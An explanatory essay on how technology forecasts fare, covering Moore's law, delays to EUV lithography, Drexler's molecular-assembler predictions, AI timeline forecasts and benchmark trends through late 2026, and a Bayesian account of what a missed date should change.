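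The computing power available for AI is growing much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but not enough to rule out chance. It also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

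These figures measure spending as well as technology. Doubling every two years means growing about 1.4-fold a year. If each dollar's worth of chips improved at that rate, buyers would have to spend about 1.8 times as much each year to produce total growth of 2.5-fold. In 1995 Moore extrapolated the growth in semiconductor sales, which had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986. At that rate, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and all of world output by the middle of the century. He concluded that growth had to slow. It did, and in 2025 the share was still below 1%.

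### A machine fifteen years late

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a very short wavelength, but it is hard to produce and handle. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes a machine that makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, then guides it with mirrors through a vacuum, because air and glass absorb it.

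An American consortium led by Intel began developing such a machine in 1997. EUV entered large-scale production in 2019, according to Yen, in *EUV lithography*, which gives these errors:

| Forecast made | Target date | Forecaster | Signed date error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| late 1990s | 2004 | the consortium | +15 |
| 2001 | 2005 | trade press, on the consortium's plans | +14 |
| mid-2000s | 2009 | three machine makers | +10 |

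The 2005 date comes from Anderson's *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled*, and the other two come from VerWey. Each error would be six years smaller if the milestone were the first machine sold for production, which the Dutch company ASML shipped in 2013. Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001) also predicted that EUV would give processors of up to 10 gigahertz in 2005 or 2006, and was wrong about both the date and the speed.

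Between the late 1990s and about 2005, the target date for EUV slipped by five years over seven or eight years, a slip rate of 0.6 to 0.7. Manufacturers then expected EUV in four years, while the formula for a steadily receding date would have given a date between about 2016 and 2019. The same method gave a date almost five years too late for the Webb telescope, but for EUV it would have been much more accurate than the manufacturers' forecast.

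Transistor counts kept rising while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography missed its predicted dates. In the mid-1990s, the industry predicted in its roadmap that chipmakers would need a new kind of lithography by 2005 to keep up with Moore's law. Instead, engineers found ways to keep using ordinary ultraviolet light, including printing a layer in several passes. ASML estimates that one generation of chips takes 34 lithography steps with the older method and nine with EUV. The older method was slower and more expensive, but it worked well enough to make EUV less urgent. Anyone who judged Moore's law in 2010 by the missed dates for EUV would have been far too pessimistic.

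### The end of the trend recedes too

Experts have been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traces how they calculated its limit. The finest line that a lens can print is

**finest line = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in, and *k* depends mostly on the resist and the manufacturing process. The formula is sound physics, but the numbers that experts put into it were assumptions about engineering:

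| Assumptions | Wavelength, in nanometres | Numerical aperture | *k* | Finest line, in nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| With larger lenses | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 480 |
| With better resists as well | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| With later light sources, and water under the lens | 193 | 1.35 | 0.28 | 40 |

Experts had ruled out larger lenses because these keep the image sharp over a much smaller depth, and chipmakers wanted a depth three times the line width. By the early 1990s, chipmakers had learned to work with a depth equal to the line width. Meanwhile, IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, the expected successor to optical lithography. Around 1980, experts expected a successor to take over by 1990, and in 1994 they still expected this to happen within three or four years.

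Moore made the same mistake in 1995, when he could not see how conventional optics would print features smaller than 180 nanometres. He recalled that he and others in the industry had once said the same about 1,000 nanometres, but he thought the new obstacle was more fundamental. Manufacturers later used ordinary ultraviolet light to print chips several generations past his limit.

The projected date for transistors to stop shrinking has kept changing. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reports that the 2015 edition of the industry's roadmap projected a stop by 2021, because further shrinking would no longer be economical. The 2013 edition had shown no such stop, according to Semiconductor Digest. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), which replaced that roadmap, projects that the length of the transistor's gate,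 the part that switches the current, will shrink until 2028. The projected end thus moved seven years later between the 2015 and 2020 editions, a slip rate of 1.4 years per year.

So a predicted date that keeps moving later doesn't show whether the forecaster is an optimist or a pessimist. In both cases, people had considered one way of doing something and overlooked others. Trends do end, though, as the rise in clock speed did, and the next warning could be right even if many earlier ones were premature.

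### Drexler's forecast from miniaturization

In 1993 *Wired* asked a hundred people in technology to name the wonders of the modern world. One answer, written by Drexler according to Elon University's predictions database, was that "trends in miniaturization point to remarkable results around 2015". He expected electronic devices to shrink to the size of molecules and to switch with about the energy of a molecular vibration, so that a million 1993 supercomputers could fit in a pocket. Two years later he also gave 2015 as the date for the first assembler.

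Chipmakers' own names for their products make the forecast look better than it is. Each generation of chips, or "node", has a name such as "2 nm", which used to describe a real dimension but no longer does. SemiWiki noted in 2016 that phones with "14 nm" or "16 nm" chips had gates about 34 nanometres long. IEEE's roadmap sets the names beside real dimensions. Metal half-pitch is half the distance from one wire to the next, and the figures after 2020 are projections:

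| Year | Node name | Gate length, in nanometres | Metal half-pitch, in nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "7" | 20 | 18 |
| 2020 | "5" | 18 | 15 |
| 2022 | "3" | 16 | 12 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | 14 | 10 |
| 2028 | "1.5" | 12 | 8 |
| 2034 | "0.7 eq" | 12 | 8 |

A buckyball, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms, is less than one nanometre across. The hit window for a forecast made in 1993 for 2015 runs from about 2008 to 2021. In 2020 gates were still about 18 times as long as a buckyball is wide, so the first part of the forecast is a miss for chips. That part had come true in the laboratory by 1999, when two groups had made a transistor from a single carbon molecule.

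The other two parts of the prediction were further off. By a rough estimate, a 2015 transistor stored 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules when it switched, thousands of times the energy of a typical molecular vibration. The fastest computer of mid-1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second. A good phone in 2015 could do a few hundred billion, equal to the speed of a few such supercomputers rather than a million.

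Miniaturization did not fall behind its trend. The trend never pointed to 2015, at least for the width of lines. Moore's figures from 1975 show that finer lines had increased density 32-fold in 16 years, which means that the width of a line halved about every 6.4 years. The finest lines were then 5,000 nanometres wide. With one nanometre as the threshold for molecular size, the formula for a target date gives

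**1975 + 6.4 × log₂(5,000 / 1) ≈ 2054**

Line widths shrank faster than this. They fell from 5,000 nanometres in 1975 to 18 in 2018, halving every 5.3 years, but even that rate gives a date of about 2040. Drexler did not say which trends he meant, and a curve for energy or for atoms per stored bit might have given an earlier date. But the best-known trend in miniaturization, which Moore found in 1995 had held for 35 years, did not support his forecast.

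### Printing lines and placing molecules

Even if chips had reached molecular dimensions in 2015, that would not have produced an assembler. Lithography controls where the edge of a region falls, but not where each atom goes, and a cube of silicon 15 nanometres on a side contains about 170,000 atoms. IEEE's target for lines 15 nanometres wide allows their width to vary by 2.3 nanometres, or about ten atoms. An assembler would have to position each reactive molecule to within a fraction of an atom's width and make it bond in the right place.

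Random variations in printed features also grow as the features shrink, according to IEEE's roadmap. The molecules in the resist are randomly placed and react at random, and the photons that expose it arrive at random. These variations average out in large features but can break a line or close a hole in small ones.

Scanning probes, like the one used to write IBM's name in xenon, can place individual atoms but are extremely slow. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999) quotes an estimate that building one computer chip this way would take 1,000 years. That seems much too short, because placing one atom every second for 1,000 years would make a cube of silicon less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. IBM researchers were already wiring more than a thousand tips together to work in parallel, but these tips stored data by punching dents in plastic and did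 not assemble molecules.

Lithography produces billions of features at once but does not control single atoms, while scanning probes control single atoms but work slowly. Decades of progress in lithography were almost no help in predicting when scanning probes would become fast enough for manufacturing.

### Could anyone have measured progress towards assemblers?

A few quantities come closer than line width, including the number of atoms researchers have arranged in a single structure. In 1989, IBM researchers arranged 35 atoms to form the company's logo. In 2016, a group at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data, about 8,000 bits, by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. If each bit counts as one placed atom, the number doubled about every 3.4 years.

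The mass of structures made of DNA has grown faster than Moore's law. The structures Paul Rothemund of Caltech described in 2006 weighed about 5 million daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). In 2017 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich reported structures of up to 1.2 billion daltons, a doubling every 1.4 years.

Each of these rates rests on two well-known results, chosen because they were impressive, and later work may have changed both rates. They also measure the wrong ability for predicting an assembler. IBM and Delft slid atoms across a surface without building anything on it, and DNA structures assemble themselves in water. Extending the DNA curve to predict an assembler would repeat the mistake made in 1993 with a different curve.

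A better measure would be how many bonds a machine can make per hour under mechanical control, and what share of them go wrong. This measure would also have a natural threshold, the error rate at which an assembler could make working copies. Drexler's advanced assembler had about a million atoms. If one placement in 10,000 went wrong, each copy would have about a hundred faults, but at one in a million, about 37% of copies would have none. A design that tolerates faults could work with a higher error rate. But no published series of this kind is nearly as well established as Moore's curve, so a forecaster can't count the doublings that remain.

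### What the comparison supports

Computing, unlike assemblers, had a product to sell at every step. Moore thought its progress owed much to customers who kept finding uses for more electronics, and to smaller transistors that were also faster and cheaper and used less power. Demand from those customers led chipmakers to fund EUV despite heavy skepticism. In 1986 reviewers for the US government told the scientists proposing it that nobody would ever need such fine lines, and in 2005 a conference speaker said nobody would ever use it to print a wafer for profit. But in 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed a total of $6 billion to it, because they needed finer lines for chips they already sold.

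Chipmakers also had a measured quantity and a shared roadmap. Suppliers of lenses, resists and light sources could see from the roadmap what the others were aiming for, and roughly when. This helped Moore's law hold, but it makes the law less useful as evidence for trusting other exponential trends, because a whole industry was working to make the forecast come true. Semiconductor Digest reports that the few companies still developing the most advanced chips now keep their own roadmaps secret, so this support has weakened.

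Comparing two fields can't establish which of these advantages mattered most. The delay to EUV lithography suggests that a roadmap and ample funding do not ensure that a particular invention arrives on time. Fusion researchers have had measurements and joint plans for decades but no power to sell, and their dates slipped too. Both cases fit the idea that sales matter most, perhaps because paying customers support work on several methods at once, and chipmakers did have another way to make the next chip when EUV was late.

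Henderson warns that explanations of this kind have a "seductive clarity" once the outcome is known. She points out that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained it with the same formula that misled the experts. Similarly, if somebody had built an assembler in 2015, people might now say that a small field with a clear goal was bound to beat a sprawling industry.

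However, some of the difference was visible at the time. Moore wrote in 1965 that, to make large chips reliably, "it is not even necessary to do any fundamental research". Drexler could not give the Senate that assurance in 1992. Anyone in 1993 could also have used Moore's published figures to check whether line widths were on course to reach molecular size by 2015.

But the same tests would have given the wrong answer about EUV in 1986, when it had no product and no place on a roadmap. A fair trial would be to sort today's unfinished technologies by whether they have sales at each step, a measured quantity and a shared plan, then wait twenty years to score their predicted dates.

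## The record of AI forecasts up to late 2026

AI now has two of the advantages that computing had and molecular assemblers lacked. AI companies have products to sell at every step, and researchers measure what those products can do. For most of its history, AI had neither advantage. Forecasters could only guess when a machine would match a person, and for decades they kept moving their dates later. In the 2020s many of the dates began moving earlier, sometimes by several years for every year that passed.

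### About twenty years away, for sixty years

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would be able to fool 30% of judges in a short text conversation. In 1956 leading researchers met at Dartmouth College, hoping to make major progress towards AI in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues say that the Dartmouth group's forecast should have been the most reliable of its time, given who made it, but it was wildly inaccurate. The predictions of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outside critic of the field, were much more accurate.

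In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 published predictions about AI, dating back to the 1950s, that a research group now called MIRI had collected. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the dates showed no sign of converging over time.

If forecasters always predict AI in twenty years, the predicted date moves back one year for every year that passes. This is a slip rate of 1, the same pattern often attributed to fusion forecasts. But most of these predictions came from different people, so the pattern doesn't show that individual forecasters kept postponing their dates. The collection also includes only what people chose to publish, and someone who thinks AI is two hundred years away has little reason to publish a forecast. With the 30%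 hit window, a twenty-year forecast stays open for 26 years. Those made before 2000 have missed, but one made in 2010 stays open until 2036.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and their 2014 paper with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, later traced the result to a spreadsheet error. The dataset didn't record who was an expert, and the column Armstrong and Sotala had used for this recorded how each forecaster had justified the prediction. Both agreed it was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that people working specifically on general AI gave substantially earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, or may have chosen the field because they were optimistic about it.

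### Dates that moved earlier

AI Impacts has also surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences, repeating some questions from one survey to the next. One question asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another asks the same about every occupation. These are the years by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance:

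| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

From 2016 to 2022, the first date hardly moved, while the second slipped by 26 years, a slip rate of 4.3 years per year. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Over all seven years, the slip rates are −2.0 and −3.1.

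The forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job should be close together, because jobs are made up of tasks. In the 2023 survey they were 69 years apart. With a gap that large, neither date means much on its own. Changes in the answers to the same question from one survey to the next are more informative, but some of the change may come from who answered, since the 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the one before.

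In 2020, the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put general AI about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, the forecast had moved to around 2031, a slip rate of about −9. The site's definition of general AI is unusually concrete and includes being able to assemble a model car from instructions.

The researchers' worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the signed date error is about −28 years on a thirty-year forecast. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open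 problems. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted such a solution. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. This was only one question, but both groups did far worse than a forecast of 50%,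 which would have scored 0.25.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd scored forecasts that he and others had made since early 2025, some for a Forecasting Research Institute panel. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
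| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | the scenario *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

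Todd's own benchmark forecasts were more accurate than most people's. By his account, superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When one of them says "in six months", he suggests reading it as six to eighteen months.

Forecasters in early 2025 had two trends to extrapolate, a slow one going back years and a faster one that had begun in 2024. Todd often picked a number halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores. He now thinks going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

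The same surprise affected all of these forecasts, so they are closer to one large miss than to a dozen independent ones. Scoring them in October 2026 also biases the results, because a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too cautious but could not yet have proved too optimistic. Todd's own median for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may still prove too high. Mullins's collection had the opposite bias, which hid the late events.

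Some benchmark scores have also fallen short of forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the same forecasters, reports that it reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of that year, and the actual figure was 81%. The recent record on benchmarks is poor, with errors in both directions, although the largest came from underestimates.

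The revenue forecasts were better. Revenue reached the superforecasters' $90 billion at least five months early. The *AI 2027* figure was too low by a factor of 1.7, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue grows by a factor of 1.7 in less than three months. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

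### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

**1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)**

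where *b* controls how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. (It has nothing to do with the horizon of a forecast.) The 80% time horizon is shorter. If *b* is 1, it is a quarter as long. A time horizon of twelve hours doesn't mean that the model works for twelve hours, since it may finish in minutes what takes a person all day.

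In March 2025, METR put the best model's 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled every seven months since 2019. Its report also suggested that the pace might have increased since 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

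Someone extrapolating from 50 minutes in March 2025 would have predicted the following for November 2026, twenty months later:

| Doubling time | Where it came from | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | the trend since 2019 | 6 hours |
| 5 months | slow end of the estimate for 2024 onwards | 13 hours |
| 4 months | its midpoint | 27 hours |
| 3 months | its fast end | 85 hours |

The six-year trend was too slow by a factor of more than four, while six data points from the latest year or so gave almost exactly the right answer. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for technology costs, where longer histories gave better forecasts. The close match at four months doesn't mean much, because METR changed the tasks in between, and the range from 13 to 85 hours shows how uncertain the forecast from those six points was.

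People who expected a much sharper acceleration were wrong at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but they had not. He put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons* later predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

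Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made the most carefully stated forecast. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the interval was too wide to show that she had been wrong, and the November figure of 27 hours is well inside her range and only a few weeks of progress above her median.

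### How much the trend can bear

Few of the longest tasks have reliable data on how long they take humans. METR (2026) had measurements for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take humans eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

Errors in the human task times seem to affect the doubling time less than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time, but an outsider can't test for this without more data.

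Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale aren't equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so part of the earlier growth was easy. But this can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes, and beyond that point equal steps are close to equally hard.

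A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons derived from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap that size matters less for dates than one might expect. If it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by

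**3.6 × log₂(33) ≈ 18 months**

at OpenAI and about 19 months at Google. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the delay has no fixed length, and the doubling time for real work is the one to extrapolate.

In METR's own tests, models also did worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a software bug, and a forecast that AI will automate research assumes that AI can do both.

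### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median estimates were later. Several newspapers then compared a new median with 2027, the old most likely year, and so overstated the delay.

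AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's past median forecasts for when an AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The 2018 figure is a rough reconstruction from a probability Kokotajlo gave at the time.

| Forecaster | Period | Median at the start | Median at the end | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
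| Kokotajlo | 2018 to December 2022 | 2070 | 2027 | −10 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 |
| Lifland | 2021 to April 2025 | 2060 | 2031 | −8 |
| Lifland | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 | January 2035 | 5 |

By April 2026 both had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier again. Extrapolating slip rates like these gives absurd results. At the end of 2022 Kokotajlo's median was about 4.5 years away and had been moving earlier by ten years per year. The formula for a steadily moving date then gives 4.5 / (1 + 10), or about five months, which would have put the AI's arrival in the spring of 2023.

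The forecasts moved partly because of new data and partly because of new opinions about the threshold. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an "automated coder" would need, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. The second change removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that makes the date about six months earlier without any new measurement of the trend.

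In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, described in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the threshold at 20:

**August 2026 + 5 × log₂(19 / 1) months ≈ May 2028**

The threshold is less arbitrary here, but people disagree about the present level. Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 in a survey, which would put the date at September 2027. A METR experiment measured 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time, METR's figures would put the date between 2029 and 2030.

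In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and found that measured quantities were moving at about 65% of its pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, although the February review had listed a closely related measure as behind.

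Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland's group took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Even in its most aggressive August forecast, the group had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

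A result this unlikely under a model can mean that the model or the measurement was wrong. The group mostly concluded that its model was wrong. But METR's range is wide, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure behind the largest change in the forecast.

### Milestones still to come

Lifland's group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, the median forecast of Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic member, was the end of 2028. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

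Nobody can yet score these forecasts, and the rapid revisions don't show whether the dates are getting more accurate. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies did, a missed date would prove little, just as Drexler's missed 2007 date proves little because the funding that Gore's question assumed didn't come.

Some bolder forecasts have already come due. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small tracking site AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five by September 2026 and marked only one correct, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably among the least careful, and five are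 too few for a useful success rate. Among these five, the people who overestimated AI were mostly making predictions about whole jobs or general intelligence. Todd's scoring mainly covers test scores and sales, so the two records are compatible.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, then restates the prediction more precisely and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

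## What a missed date should change, by probability theory

A missed date is evidence against the forecast that gave it. Its strength depends on how unlikely the miss was under that forecast, compared with how unlikely it was under some rival view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

**odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the miss under the forecast / chance of the miss under the rival)**

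### The assembler dates at two levels of confidence

In 1995 *Wired* published five predicted dates for the first molecular assembler, with a mean of 2011. They came without probabilities, so we have to supply some. Suppose the arrival date is normally distributed around 2011 with a standard deviation of five years, which gives about a two-thirds chance of an assembler between 2006 and 2016. The rival hypothesis is that nobody was close, and that each year since 1995 has had a 1% chance of producing the first assembler if none existed yet. Someone undecided in 1995 might have given each hypothesis 50%.

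In 2026 there is still no assembler. That is three standard deviations after 2011, so the 2011 hypothesis gave this outcome a chance of only 0.135%. The 1% hypothesis gave it 0.99³¹, or 73%. The probability of the 2011 hypothesis is now

**0.00135 / (0.00135 + 0.73) ≈ 0.2%**

With a standard deviation of fifteen years, the same miss does much less damage:

| Standard deviation around 2011 | Chance it gave to no assembler by 2026 | Probability of the 2011 hypothesis now | Chance of an assembler by 2036, using both hypotheses |
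|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.13% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10 years | 7% | 8% | 16% |
| 15 years | 16% | 18% | 20% |

The 18% is slightly too low, because a curve that wide puts 14% of its probability before 1995, when everyone knew that no assembler existed. Removing that part raises the result to 20%. Either way, both forecasts named the same year and missed it, but the vaguer one keeps about a fifth of the probability and the sharper one almost none, because a miss counts against a forecast in proportion to its confidence.

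If the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's "almost certainly by 2020" meant a 95% probability, it left a 5% chance of a miss. A forecast that gave the technology a 1% chance of arriving each year from 2006, if it hadn't arrived already, left an 87% chance. The miss therefore shifts the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of about 17 in favor of the slower one.

The same observation is only weak evidence that assemblers are impossible. The chance of seeing none by 2026 was 100% if nobody can ever build one and 73% under the 1% hypothesis, so the odds shift toward impossibility by a factor of only 1.4.

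### Dates that recede without an error

Suppose a milestone has a constant hazard rate of 2.3%, meaning that each year it has a 2.3% chance of happening if it hasn't happened already. The median wait is then about 30 years, because 0.977³⁰ is roughly one half. If ten years pass and nothing happens, the median wait is still 30 years. A forecaster who knows the hazard rate exactly will move the predicted date one year later every year, a slip rate of 1, without making any mistake. The chance that the milestone still hasn't happened after sixty years, and that this forecaster is still saying "thirty years away", is 0.977⁶⁰, or about 25%.

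The old joke that fusion is always 30 years away doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were bad, because under a constant hazard the expected wait stays the same until fusion arrives. It would show they were bad if the forecasters had claimed that fusion was getting closer.

Whether a wait should shrink or grow depends on how the hazard changes. John Cook contrasts people, atoms and technologies in *The Lindy effect* (2012). The older a person is, the fewer years they can expect to have left, because the hazard of dying rises with age. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard, so its age makes no difference. A technology that has lasted a long time tends to last longer still. Here are four ways of forecasting an assembler from 1995, with the median number of years still to wait if it hasn't arrived:

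| Distribution of the arrival date | In 2005 | In 2015 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal around 2011, standard deviation 5 years | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal around 2011, standard deviation 15 years | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Constant hazard of 2.3% a year | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Constant hazard of unknown size, work starting in 1995 | 10 | 20 | 31 |

The median date moves later in every row, even where the wait gets shorter. With the fifteen-year standard deviation, it moves from 2018 to 2024 to 2032. A forecaster could write down that curve in 1995, never revise it, and still have a slip rate of 0.6 over the first ten years and about 0.75 after that.

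In the last row, the wait keeps growing even though the hazard never changes. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains why. If the hazard were high, the event would probably have happened already, so each uneventful year is evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose every hazard from zero up to some maximum *K* is equally likely at the start. Once *t* years have passed, with *t* large compared with 1/*K*, the chance that the event has not yet happened is about 1/(*Kt*), and the best estimate of the current hazard is about 1/*t*. The median further wait then equals the time already spent waiting.

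Pierre-Simon Laplace found the yearly version in the early 19th century. After *n* failures in a row, his rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. Someone using it would estimate after ten years of work that the goal was about ten years away, and after twenty years that it was about twenty years away. This is a slip rate of 2, the same rate Turchi described for fusion. A forecaster who knew only how long people had been trying would have given the same dates that Turchi presented as failed promises.

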